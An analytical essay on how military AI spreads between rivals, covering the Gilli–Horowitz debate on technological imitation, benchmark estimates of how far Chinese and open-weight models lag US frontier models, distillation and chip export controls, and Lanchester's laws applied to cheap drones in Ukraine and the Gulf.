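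Robert Farley, a professor who writes on military technology, pointed out in The Diplomat's *Is China's Path to Military Parity With the US Through Intellectual Property Theft Doomed?* (2019) that if the Gillis were right, first-mover advantage might be growing when most people thought it was shrinking. In a second column for The Diplomat, he questioned whether the *Dreadnought* and stealth were comparable. The *Dreadnought* mostly rearranged existing technologies, while stealth required new research. Japan and the United States had also thought of an all-big-gun battleship before Britain but built theirs more slowly. Farley suggested that the closer modern equivalent to the *Dreadnought* was the guided weapon, another new combination of existing parts, which China had mastered more effectively than stealth.

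The Gillis replied in the first part of *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) that their theory explains change over time, not why one weapon is harder to copy than another of the same period. They also thought the contrast between the *Dreadnought* and the F-22 was overstated, because the *Dreadnought* used very new turbines and fire-control equipment, and the F-22 improved on technologies from earlier American aircraft. Their reply is a reasonable defence of the comparison, but if the theory only compares the most advanced weapons of different eras, it does not settle whether a given AI system will be hard to copy now.

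Farley argued more broadly that many important weapons are not especially difficult to make. Many industrialised countries could build cruise and ballistic missiles, and whether they do depends on their priorities and on international norms. He called this "discretionary" diffusion and included chemical and even nuclear weapons in it. He argued that governments sign treaties against the spread of such weapons because the technical barriers are too low to stop it. He added that the Gillis said little about export controls or the legal arms trade, and that this trade may spread know-how better than hacking does because the seller helps.

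Farley also noted that China was behind the United States in stealth but ahead of everyone else. In the second part of their reply, the Gillis argued that second place may be worth little when fighters compete with radars that keep improving. A Soviet physicist had published the theory of reducing radar reflections in 1962, yet in 2019 no country except the United States had a stealth bomber like the B-2.

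The dispute with Horowitz continued in *Correspondence: Military-Technological Imitation and Rising Powers* (2019), in which he and Shahryar Pasandideh responded to the article and the Gillis replied. The Gillis had earlier listed Horowitz among the scholars who think that copying particular technologies is not difficult, and that the hard part is changing an organisation to use them. Horowitz had already written in 2018 that stealth was uniquely difficult to copy compared with other military technologies of the past few hundred years. If he is right, the Gillis built a general theory partly on the modern case that most favours it. They have other cases, including Chinese copies of older Russian fighters, though these are also jet fighters. One Chinese engine reportedly needed an overhaul every thirty flying hours, compared with four hundred for the Russian aircraft.

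More recent evidence on fighters still mostly supports the Gillis. Military Times' *China studied US stealth aircraft and learned the wrong lessons* (2026) reports an analysis by Major Derek Ecklebe of the US Air Force. He finds that China reproduced features of the F-35 in its newer J-35 but prioritised hardware over adaptable software and new tactics, and that unreliable engines limit how often the J-20 can fly. As an American officer, Ecklebe has reason to think well of American aircraft, but he also calls Chinese air defences formidable because they link radars, passive sensors and satellites to shared command centres. This suggests that China can integrate complicated systems, at least when defending its own territory. Ecklebe attributes American superiority to tactics as well as technology, which is closer to Horowitz's view than to the Gillis'.

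### Applying the theories to three systems

Stealth fighters have spread slowly, as both Horowitz and the Gillis would expect of a technology that is expensive, complex and purely military. But nobody would have expected China to take so long based on cost and organisation alone. China had the money, and a new fighter does not threaten the position of fighter pilots. Engines, software and manufacturing caused most of the delay, which the Gillis explain better than Horowitz does.

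The theories differ on how a small attack drone with onboard target recognition would spread. Such a drone identifies a vehicle through its own camera and steers into it, so an enemy cannot stop it by jamming the operator's radio link. Horowitz's theory implies that it should spread quickly, because it is cheap and image recognition has a large civilian market. But armed forces may be slow to buy it in quantity if it competes with established weapons. Horowitz noted that the US Air Force, which fighter pilots dominate, had been hesitant about uncrewed aircraft. The Navy had declined to develop its experimental X-47B into an armed stealth drone, and paid instead for a refuelling drone that would support crewed fighters. The US Army is acquiring few drones compared with the number Ukraine makes, which is consistent with this reluctance.

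The Gillis were much more sceptical about drones. In *Is China Ahead of America in Next-Generation Unmanned Aircraft?*, Gilli and Gilli (2018) assessed a Chinese stealth drone and wrote that software for autonomous decisions would probably be the greatest obstacle. They also argued that a drone adds little to a poor network, since a network performs only as well as its weakest node. In an interview with Gady (2019), *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way to Military-Technological Superiority*, Mauro Gilli said that the debate on drone warfare had "almost completely faded away". He said that drones were vulnerable to basic countermeasures and that most countries lacked the communications to use them.

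That forecast was wrong for small drones. In ChinaTalk's *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, Horowitz later discussed drones in Ukraine as an example of "precise mass", the use of accurate weapons in large numbers. The Gillis had mainly studied larger and more sophisticated aircraft, and their theory depends on failure having serious consequences. A software fault in a fighter can kill the pilot, but if a cheap drone misses, its operator can launch another. Target recognition does make a drone somewhat harder to copy well, because an enemy will use decoys and camouflage. The side that meets these tactics in battle can correct its software, while a rival with last year's copy cannot. The advantage would come from recent combat experience and would need constant renewal.

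A language model used for strike planning is the hardest to classify. Suppose it reads intelligence reports, proposes targets, matches them to available weapons and drafts orders for an officer to approve. Under Horowitz's theory, the model itself should spread quickly because it is commercial, but the system around it should not, because it needs classified data, protection against spoofing and links to weapons. The system may also disrupt a military's organisation a good deal. Horowitz expected battle-management systems to require new specialities, as well as changes in promotion to empower people who understand both operations and AI.

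The Gillis also expect the links to sensors and weapons to be difficult. They wrote that countries would have to invest heavily and learn through trial and error before they could build AI into weapon systems. But their point about tacit knowledge applies poorly to the model. They quote the former defence secretary Ashton Carter and his co-authors, who wrote that "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen". A trained model is written down, as a file of numbers. The engineers who trained it may have plenty of tacit knowledge, but a rival with the file and enough computing power can run the model without it. Building a jet engine from a blueprint, by contrast, also takes tacit knowledge. The point does apply to the planners' own experience, because no such file contains their judgement about which targets are worth striking or which reports to distrust.

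The theories therefore imply that a complete strike-planning system should spread more slowly than the model inside it, but they differ on how much a strong commercial AI industry helps a country build the rest of the system. According to MITRE's *Arming the Eagle, Outpacing the Dragon* (2022), China follows an "absorptive" strategy of acquiring foreign technology, by purchase, reverse engineering or theft, and blending civilian and military industry at home. The Gillis would expect both methods to achieve less than China hopes, while Horowitz would expect the civilian link to help wherever military AI resembles commercial AI.

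The most useful test would be a country with excellent commercial AI but little experience of building advanced weapons. If it fielded a reliable strike-planning system within a year or two of the leader, that would be strong evidence against the Gillis' theory, at least for AI. If it had the money, the models and a military willing to reorganise, but spent a decade fixing faults in how the software worked with its sensors, that would support their theory. A long delay alone would prove little, because officers might have refused to change how they worked, which would support Horowitz's theory, or the government might never have wanted the system much, which would support neither.

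Outsiders will find it hard to tell these cases apart. Horowitz warned that a rival's progress in AI is much harder to measure than the building of an aircraft carrier, and the Gillis made a similar point about the Chinese drone, a mock-up at an air show. A photograph does not show the drone's sensors and software, which matter most.

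## How much of military AI can be kept from rivals

A strike-planning system like the one American officers used in the war with Iran has four layers: the model, compute, operational data and integration. Compute means the chips and processing time needed to train and run the model. Operational data, such as radar tracks, drone video and records of earlier strikes, describe a particular enemy in a particular place. Integration connects the other three layers to sensors, weapons and the officers who give the orders. A rival can get one layer without the others, and the United States controls some layers far better than others.

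Most of the worry about rivals obtaining military AI concerns the models. Elbaum (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* that the Pentagon's most advanced systems depend on models from companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, so an adversary can copy the most important part of these systems without breaking into any military network. He grants that a frontier model is necessary but not sufficient for an operational edge.

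### How far behind the followers are

Any estimate of the gap needs a set of tests, which researchers call benchmarks, and a way of turning scores into months. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* reports the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation's (CAISI) own tests of a leading Chinese model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers only hacking. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, separates benchmarks whose questions are public from private ones. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for open models, compares the length of task that models can complete. The most recent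 estimate, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), compares release dates up to 3 December 2026.

| Source | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by a stricter rule |
| NIST | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, April 2026 | About 8 months |
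| AISI | Open-weight and closed models on hacking, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open-weight and closed models | 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks, 8 to 10 on private ones |
| Mozilla | Open-weight and closed models by length of task | 4.4 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and closed models | 64 days on release, 93 days on 3 December 2026 |

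The largest disagreements come from the choice of tests. By DeepSeek's figures, V4 Pro was level with American models about two months old. CAISI, which had fixed its list of tests in advance, found it level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. On well-known mathematics and science questions, V4 Pro came within six percentage points of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On a programming test that CAISI had kept private, it scored 44 percent to GPT-5.5's 78, and on a set of hacking challenges it scored 32 percent to GPT-5.5's 71. CAISI puts all the results on a scale where each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 was 460 points ahead, so its odds of solving a given task were about twelve times as good.

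A company can tune its model to the kind of question that appears in public tests, and Epoch AI thinks it plausible that makers of open-weight models do this more aggressively than makers of closed models. That would explain why the LessWrong analysis finds that open-weight models lag nearly twice as far behind on private benchmarks as on public ones.

Epoch AI's estimate of a four-month lag also depends on a lenient rule, which counts an open model as having caught up unless the closed model is better by a statistically significant margin. If the open model has to score higher, the lag is six months. The average gap was eight points on the index, and Epoch AI finds that the frontier has been rising by 14 points a year, which would make the lag nearly seven months. Scharre's figure of three months is Epoch AI's estimate from October 2025, when the average gap was about seven points, only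 slightly smaller than in the spring of 2026.

Raschka counts the lag from the day a model's weights became public back to the first day a publicly available closed model had matched its score. By this measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on 4 November 2026. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open model had come out in the intervening 29 days. The lag drops with each major open release and then grows by a day every day, so a release-day figure will usually be lower than an average like Epoch's. Raschka used an Artificial Analysis index designed for comparisons over time. On another of the firm's indexes, K3.1 Pro scored 55 at launch, ahead of every closed model except Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 58 (Willison, 2026).

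Stanford's 2026 AI Index compares performance rather than time, and found a gap of 2.7 percent between the top American and Chinese models (reported in Caixin Global, 2026). Elbaum traces the figure to Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes between pairs of answers, where the gap was 17 percent in 2023. The percentage is easy to misread if it refers to the models' ratings. On a rating of 1,500, 2.7 percent is about 40 points, and by the usual formula the better model would win about 56 votes in 100. Voters may also see little difference between two good answers to an everyday question, even if one model is much better at difficult work.

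Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 lowered estimates of America's AI lead over China. American officials and company leaders had taken comfort in a lead of six to twelve months, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Interconnects' *Kimi K3* put the new gap at perhaps three to five months. K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot chose, according to scaling01 (2026), *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. But a week after the launch, British and American government institutes published a joint test of K3's hacking ability, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). K3 scored 32.2 percent, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent, according to Shen (2026), *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

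The private tests deserve more weight for military purposes, because an enemy will create problems that nobody has published. On those tests, the leading Chinese model was about eight months behind in the spring of 2026. Chinese models have since cut the gap on public tests to two or three months, but it is unclear how much of that gain would appear on private tests.

### How followers catch up

Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines how companies with so much less compute stay close to the leaders, and argues that they are unlikely to do so by inventing better methods. Most of a laboratory's compute goes into experiments, so richer companies can try more ideas. They also pay better, with junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earning about twice as much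 as those at DeepSeek after adjustment for living costs.

Copying methods is easier. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model (one trained to work through a problem at length before answering), several other laboratories produced their own within months. Academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release, although the company had released only limited information. Knowing that a method works encourages others to work on it. Researchers also take methods with them when they change employers. But they move both to and from the United States, and the great majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

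Open weights let a follower build on an existing model instead of starting from nothing. According to one explanation that aiproem heard from people in the field and reports in *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs*, DeepSeek publishes a base model close to the frontier and other Chinese laboratories improve it with further training. On that account, the Chinese industry depends heavily on one company for its base models.

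A company can distil a stronger model through an ordinary paid account, without needing a leaked file. It sends the model a very large number of questions and saves the answers, along with any visible reasoning, as training material. Epoch AI reports that about 4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) were enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, and that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and Moonshot of the same practice.

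As an example of the savings, Elbaum cites a model that Stanford researchers made for $600 in 2023, which followed instructions about as well as one that had cost $82,000 to train. The comparison overstates the savings because the $600 covered only the last step, in which the team used another company's model to teach Meta's Llama to follow instructions. Meta had already completed the expensive training.

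Epoch AI's estimate, which it calls weak, is that distillation reduces the compute a follower needs by a factor of several, but probably not ten. The benefit falls quickly as the distilled model gets smaller. On a mathematics competition, DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8 percent, a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 percent, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9 percent. A model that has to act over many steps also needs to learn by trial and error, so its maker still has to build practice environments and pay for the training.

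Together, these methods have been enough to keep the gap to months. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on Epoch AI's index in January 2026, and GPT-5 had scored 150 in August 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 used about one eleventh as much training compute as GPT-5, though its estimate for GPT-5 is speculative.

### Keeping a model off the market

A laboratory can prevent others from distilling a model by not selling access to it. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos in spring 2026, but gave several large technology companies access through Project Glasswing so they could find and fix weaknesses before attackers had a similar model. OpenAI set up a "trusted access" programme for thousands of verified security specialists.

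But a rival that is behind needs only one strong model to learn from. AISI attributes some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it has seen to two models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Both came out in April 2026, and OpenAI offered paid access to GPT-5.5.

*Čínské překvapení*, an article in the Czech business newspaper Hospodářské noviny, concludes from Kimi K3.1 Pro that restricting access did not help the American laboratories. This may be true of programming and general ability. In hacking, where the companies have restricted access most, the best open-weight model was still six to seven months behind in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Restricted release may have contributed to the longer lag. But K3 did badly on the government hacking test when it was close to the frontier in other areas, so Chinese developers may also have put less effort into hacking.

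Models that companies keep entirely to themselves make the American lead larger than public comparisons suggest. Raschka and Epoch AI both acknowledge that their figures leave out these models. OpenAI has published some evidence using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads the results as a huge leap from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2, with a further gap between GPT-6.2 and OpenAI's next internal model. Perplexity covers only the first stage of training, so nobody can convert the gap into months of lead.

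Chinese companies hold models back too. Moonshot sold access to K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026, twelve days before it published the weights, so by Raschka's method the Chinese lag was really 52 days. It had also removed material on cyberattacks from the training data. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, compared with 33 percent for its predecessor. Moonshot could therefore build a better hacking model than the one it released, and presumably so could a Chinese military laboratory with the same methods. According to Inc. Russia, China has required companies since 16 October to register exports of certain AI technologies, including open-weight models. If Beijing uses the rule to stop publication, outsiders will know less about Chinese progress.

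The American lead is probably larger in unreleased models than in released ones, because American laboratories have much more compute than their rivals for training models they do not sell. But a model that stays inside a laboratory gives the Pentagon no advantage. The advantage depends on how early the military gets the model and how long everyone else has to wait for it.

The government has taken some steps to get models earlier. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give it access to leading models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the arrangement as licensing in practice. The withdrawal showed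 that Washington can take a model off the market, though it lasted only 19 days. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the voluntary framework reportedly excludes open-source models, which American companies also publish. Amazon released the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December, at a level Anthropic had reached about six months earlier.

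Elbaum proposes giving the military a longer head start by placing Pentagon liaisons inside AI companies to learn what their next models could do. When a liaison saw a breakthrough, the Pentagon and the company would agree on a staggered release, giving the military exclusive use of the model for a period before the public got it.

Staggered release might work against distillation, because a follower cannot start copying a model's answers until it can query the model. The exclusive period would then add to the usual lag. To reach Scharre's goal of an eighteen-month lead, the company would have to keep the model off the market for fourteen months if the lag is four months, or for ten months if it is the eight months that CAISI found.

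Holding back a release is a lot to ask of a company that depends on selling its newest model, and another American company could release something similar in the meantime. Rivals could also begin work before the release if they heard about the method from a former employee or guessed it. The largest gap between American and Chinese models that Epoch AI has measured since 2023 was 14 months. An 18-month lead would exceed that, at a time when Chinese laboratories are much stronger than in 2023.

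Scharre's eighteen-month goal matches the upper end of an estimate he cites from Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Clark estimated in April 2026 that the best hacking abilities of that time would be openly available in 12 to 18 months. Scharre does not derive the goal from a model of how AI spreads. For hacking, a lead approaching a year seems possible, since followers were already half a year behind and several companies have reasons to be careful. There is less reason to expect a lead that long in the general ability to read reports, write software and compare plans, because companies want to sell that ability to everyone.

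Scharre would also let American companies share information about distillation without fear of antitrust suits, and impose sanctions on Chinese firms that practise it. After K3's release in July, the White House stepped up its accusations and hinted at sanctions and a ban on American companies' use of Chinese models. By the end of that week, 235 companies had signed a letter against restricting open models, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*. Nvidia published the letter, Microsoft and IBM signed it, and Google and OpenAI joined a day later.

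### Chips

Chips are much easier to withhold than models because only a few factories can make the most advanced ones, and those factories need machines from Japan, the Netherlands and the United States. The United States began banning exports of high-end AI chips to China in 2022, and it also restricts chip-making equipment. The first Trump administration had already pressed the Netherlands to halt sales of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits. China has made progress with deep ultraviolet immersion machines, an older type that Scharre describes as unrestricted. Congress has been advancing a bill to tighten the equipment controls.

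American policy has been inconsistent. In January 2026 the Trump administration approved sales to China of the H200, an advanced Nvidia chip. By April the Commerce Department had licensed limited quantities and Nvidia had orders from Chinese customers, but no chips had been transferred. Scharre wants the ban restored, arguing that chips are scarce and each one sold to China leaves one fewer for American users. Chinese companies could also rent chips through the cloud without importing any. CNAS noted that on 16 November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on such remote access.

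Nobody can observe how fast China would have advanced with free access to chips, so the evidence on whether controls have slowed it is indirect. The average Chinese lag of seven months is consistent both with controls holding China back and with China keeping up despite them. Tang Jie, who runs Zhipu AI, has said that the gap with the United States may be widening. In April 2026 Epoch AI thought the gap unlikely to narrow much over the next two or three years, because of export controls and the difficulty of expanding Chinese chip production. Kimi K3 appeared three months later and was only 95 days behind, compared with 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 when its weights came out.

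K3 is hard for either side to use as evidence because the White House accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips and of training on Anthropic's outputs. If the accusation is true, the controls failed to keep banned chips from Moonshot, and K3 shows little about what a Chinese laboratory can do with the chips it is allowed to have.

Zhipu AI's GLM-5 is a better test, because the company trained it entirely on Huawei chips, according to aicentral's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*. In February 2026 the model scored 146.6 on Epoch's index, slightly below OpenAI's o3, which was then ten months old. So China can train a respectable model without Nvidia, though perhaps with a longer lag. One model is not enough to separate the effect of the chips from the skill of the laboratory.

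The controls may matter more for running models than for training them, because a laboratory trains a model once, but the cost of running it grows with every user and task. A government can still run one copy easily. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Kimi K3's file takes up about 1.56 terabytes and that Mozilla's recommended setup uses at least 64 AI chips, which is too much for most people who download the model but not for an army.

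How much compute a whole military would need depends on how it uses the model. As a rule of thumb, a model performs two operations per token for each active parameter, meaning each parameter it uses for that token. DeepSeek-R1 has 37 billion active parameters, so each token takes about 74 billion operations. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ operations, enough to run the finished model on about 54 trillion tokens.

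The Pentagon has given three million people access to language models. If each of them used 10,000 tokens a day, roughly a few conversations, they would take about five years to use as much compute as R1's training did. If each had software agents using a million tokens a day, they would take 18 days. A million tokens a day is a reasonable figure for agents, since AISI allowed a model up to 100 million for one attempt at breaking into a simulated company network.

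Chip controls would therefore do little to limit a Chinese military that used AI to answer questions and write summaries, but they would be a much greater constraint if it wanted agents in every headquarters. Scharre compares compute to a country's manufacturing capacity in the industrial age. The comparison suits a long contest between whole economies better than a short war, because controls limit the country's total supply of chips, not the military's share. In a crisis, the Chinese government could move chips from civilian users to the armed forces, so the military would probably be the last to run short.

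A ship or a field headquarters that loses its link to distant data centres has to run a model on its own hardware. By Mozilla's figures, the best open-weight model that fits on a single server scores 10 points below the top model on the Artificial Analysis index, and the best that fits on a single chip scores 23 points below. Anyone using small open-weight models has this disadvantage, but Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics chip match what frontier models could do a year or less earlier.

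### Data and integration

No company sells the operational data that a military collects. In its 39-day campaign against Iran, the United States carried out more than 13,000 strikes, and Iran launched more than 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones at countries in the region. Records from the campaign could help train a model to distinguish reports that led to real targets from mistaken ones, and to recognize how Iranian crews hid their launchers. China can learn some of this from satellites and news reports, but it doesn't have the sensor recordings or the records of officers' decisions.

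However, data from Iran are less useful against a different enemy. They contain little about Chinese destroyers or the Taiwan Strait, and they go out of date as opponents change their methods. China collects its own data on American ships and aircraft in the western Pacific, and the United States can't stop it from doing so. Even if each country keeps its records secret, the other can still have useful records of its own.

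Secrecy inside the Pentagon can also keep data from the people who need it. The department's AI strategy of January 2026 requires officials who refuse to share data with authorised users to justify the refusal within seven days. Elbaum wants a permanent process that feeds fresh data from the theatre of operations into the newest models, with automated safety checks.

A rival can download an open-weight model and adapt it to its own specialised data. An organisation can do this in hours on a single high-end chip, as aicentral explains. AISI lists two other benefits of such models: users can run them privately, and no supplier can alter or withdraw them. These benefits are important for an army that would otherwise depend on a foreign company. The American military has better models but depends on suppliers for them, and the Commerce Department's action in June showed how suddenly a closed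 model can become unavailable.

Integration leaves the United States with little to withhold. Palantir's Maven Smart System brings intelligence from many sources into one display for American analysts, and Anduril's Lattice connects sensors to weapons. China would learn something from stealing either program, but it could not use American connections to operate Chinese radars and missiles. It has to build and test its own connections, and American export controls affect that work mainly by restricting the chips it requires.

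Some uses need very little integration. An officer can give a model text and have it translate intercepted messages, summarise reports or criticise a plan. Rivals will benefit fastest from downloaded models in this kind of staff work, where they need only the file, some chips and their own documents. But a system that finds a moving ship and passes its position to a missile in flight needs all four layers, and having a frontier model a few months earlier would do little to make up for a missing radar or data link.

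## What decides the outcome when both sides have similar AI

Two militaries with equally good AI can still differ in how many weapons they have and how well they use them. Both Cold War offsets used better weapons to make up for smaller numbers. AI may instead favor larger numbers, because the same program that flies one cheap aircraft can fly ten thousand, so a country with large factories can gain strength by building more of them.

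### How numbers beat quality

During the First World War, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out how the size of a force and the quality of its weapons combine in a battle of aimed fire. Under his square law, a force's fighting strength equals the rate at which each of its units destroys enemy units, multiplied by the square of the number of its own units.

Suppose one side has A units that each destroy enemy units at a rate of a per minute, and the other has B units with a rate of b. At any moment the first side is losing bB units per minute and the second is losing aA. As both sides shrink, the difference aA² − bB² stays constant, because both terms fall at the same rate, 2abAB per minute. The side that starts with the larger term therefore still has units when the other has none.

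If 100 tanks fight 300 of the same quality, each of the 100 has three enemies shooting at it, while each of the 300 has, on average, a third of one. The smaller force therefore loses tanks nine times as fast in proportion to its size, and would need tanks nine times as effective to fight to a draw.

The law assumes that every unit can see and hit every enemy unit, and that a unit switches to a new target as soon as it destroys the last one. It also assumes that nobody retreats, runs out of ammunition or receives reinforcements. Numbers matter less when these conditions fail. If only a few units can fight at a time, or if gunners fire into an area without knowing exactly where the enemy is, strength is closer to effectiveness times numbers. Lanchester's second law, the linear law, covers such cases. Under it, a force outnumbered three to one needs only three times the effectiveness to match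 its enemy. Both laws can fail when one side has stealth. An enemy that cannot see the aircraft shooting at it has an effectiveness of zero, however large it is, until the stealthy side runs out of missiles.

Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues examine how AI affects the trade-off between quality and quantity in *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (RAND, January 2026). ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* describes their example, which pits 300 advanced autonomous fighters against 950 cheaper drones. If each fighter is nine times as effective as a drone, the fighters' strength is 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the drones' is 950², or 902,500. The drones win with about 304 left, but the margin is narrow, since 900 drones would only have drawn.

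ScienceBlog says each fighter can kill nine enemies for every one lost, but its calculation works only if one fighter kills nine times as fast as one drone. Under the square law, the fighters shoot down 646 drones and lose all 300 of their own, or about two drones for each fighter. If they shot down nine for each loss, they could destroy 2,700 drones and would win easily. The winner therefore depends on which of the two laws applies, and real air combat probably falls somewhere between them.

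The figure of nine comes from 1945, when Germany's Me 262 jet had about that advantage over the American P-51D Mustang. The RAND team suggests that this is roughly the best any side can hope for against a sophisticated opponent. One aircraft is weak evidence for a general limit. Besides being outnumbered, the jets were short of fuel and trained pilots, and Allied pilots learned to attack them as they took off and landed.

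The argument about money is stronger. RAND estimates that China's crewed J-20 would cost 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter resembling the XQ-58 Valkyrie, an experimental American drone. To match the robotic fighters a country could buy for the same money, a crewed fighter would have to be 22 times as effective under the square law but only 4.7 times as effective under the linear law, which a very good fighter might be. In the past, the side that chose numbers usually had to spend more in total, but with robotic aircraft it might spend less.

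Part of the saving comes from not having to spend years training pilots. An air force could store such aircraft and test them occasionally, as it does with missiles. AI could also make real battles fit Lanchester's assumptions more closely. Thousands of people flying drones separately would often attack the same target, but Scharre expects future swarms to coordinate themselves while a commander directs the swarm as a whole. Because every copy of a program flies equally well, an air force with excellent pilots would lose part of its advantage over one with mediocre pilots.

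CSIS's *Updating Augustine's Law* finds that autonomous aircraft could be more affordable than crewed ones, but it also warns about the trend in their cost. The savings could disappear if air forces keep adding features.

The RAND study's second competition is between hiding and finding. The study argues that AI could just as well thicken the fog of war as clear it, because software could manage decoys, fake radio traffic and troop movements timed for gaps in satellite coverage. Many people instead expect AI to make the battlefield transparent by combining data from every sensor. One of the study's arguments against this is that combining sensor data is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case quickly. This argument is weaker than it seems, because computers often find good enough answers to NP-hard problems. A better argument in the study is that no AI can analyse information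 it doesn't have, so a side that hides well can keep confusing an enemy that has more computing power.

Heitzenrater and colleagues expect less change in the third competition, between centralised and decentralised command. Front-line units and headquarters will each still know things that the other does not, so senior officers will probably keep setting objectives and letting local units decide how to reach them. In the fourth, between cyber offence and defence, AI might help the defender most by writing software with fewer flaws, although AI systems also give attackers something new to break into. They recommend that the US military look for uses of AI that exploit mass, deception, decentralised command and cyber resilience, but China could follow the same advice.

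### Drones in Ukraine and the Gulf

The wars in Ukraine and Iran provide prices for the cheap side of this trade. The prices below come mostly from Scharre. The Lancet and Reaper prices come from Ruzic (2026), *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, an article for the US Army War College on how different militaries buy AI weapons.

| Weapon | Approximate cost of one |
|---|---|
| Shahed, an Iranian attack drone | $35,000, or $7,000 by some recent estimates |
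| Lancet, a Russian attack drone | $30,000–35,000 |
| Drone boat of the kind Ukraine uses | $300,000 |
| Merops, which intercepts drones | $15,000 |
| Coyote, which intercepts drones | $125,000 |
| Patriot interceptor missile | $4 million |
| MQ-9 Reaper drone | More than $30 million |
| E-3 Sentry radar aircraft | $300 million |

A Patriot interceptor costs at least 114 times as much as the Shahed drone it shoots down, but the target it protects can be worth far more than the interceptor. Iranian missiles destroyed one E-3 on the ground, leaving the United States with 15, and hit five refuelling aircraft.

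Running out of interceptors was a bigger problem than their price. In the 39-day war the United States used about half of its Patriot missiles and between 50 and 80 percent of its THAAD interceptors, which stop ballistic missiles at high altitude. Rebuilding those stocks will take years. Lanchester's laws describe this kind of fighting poorly because the drones and interceptors were not shooting at each other. If a base has 100 interceptors and each one stops a drone, the 101st drone gets through. An attacker with enough cheap drones can exhaust a much more sophisticated defence, unless the defender also has a cheap way to stop them. A Merops interceptor costs less than a Shahed drone at the higher estimate of the Shahed's price, and about twice as much at the lower one.

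In Ukraine, drones now cause most Russian casualties, as artillery once did. Ukrainian drone boats and anti-ship missiles sank 13 ships of Russia's Black Sea Fleet in two years. Ruzic cites trackers who counted about 2,800 Russian Lancet drone strikes by mid-2024. Russia claims that 77.7 percent hit their targets, though that figure deserves some suspicion. Some Lancets use smuggled Nvidia Jetson modules for autonomous targeting. A drone needs only one small chip, which is much easier to smuggle than the thousands of large ones in a data centre.

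None of these weapons depends on the best AI in the world. Many Ukrainian drones can steer themselves over the last few hundred metres if jamming cuts the link to the pilot, and some with a range of 600 miles find their way by comparing camera images with stored satellite pictures. Slightly better guidance software would help, but probably less than having ten times as many drones.

### Whether numbers favour China

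Most small military drones are based on civilian ones, and the Chinese company DJI dominates the civilian market. The American military won't buy from DJI, so it pays much more for American-made drones, many of which still have Chinese parts. The Pentagon has committed over a billion dollars to produce 340,000 drones by 2027, or about $3,000 each, and the Army wants at least a million by 2028. Ukraine makes four times that many in a year, though its economy is 1/140th the size of America's, according to Scharre.

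The United States has sometimes increased production very quickly. After Defense Secretary Robert Gates made armoured vehicles for Iraq and Afghanistan a priority in 2007, the military fielded 10,000 in about a year and a half. But by then the roadside bombs that made them necessary had been killing soldiers for years.

A long war would make factories more important. Peter Layton, a researcher at Griffith University in Australia, cites a RAND study of the lessons China has taken from the war in Ukraine to argue that American industry could not replace combat losses quickly. The American technological lead would shrink as the war went on, because the best weapons would be lost first and take the longest to replace. People would matter too. *Ghost in the Machine* (2025), a historical article in the Texas National Security Review, argues that when technologically equal opponents fight for survival,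 each keeps escalating until only large numbers of people can decide the outcome.

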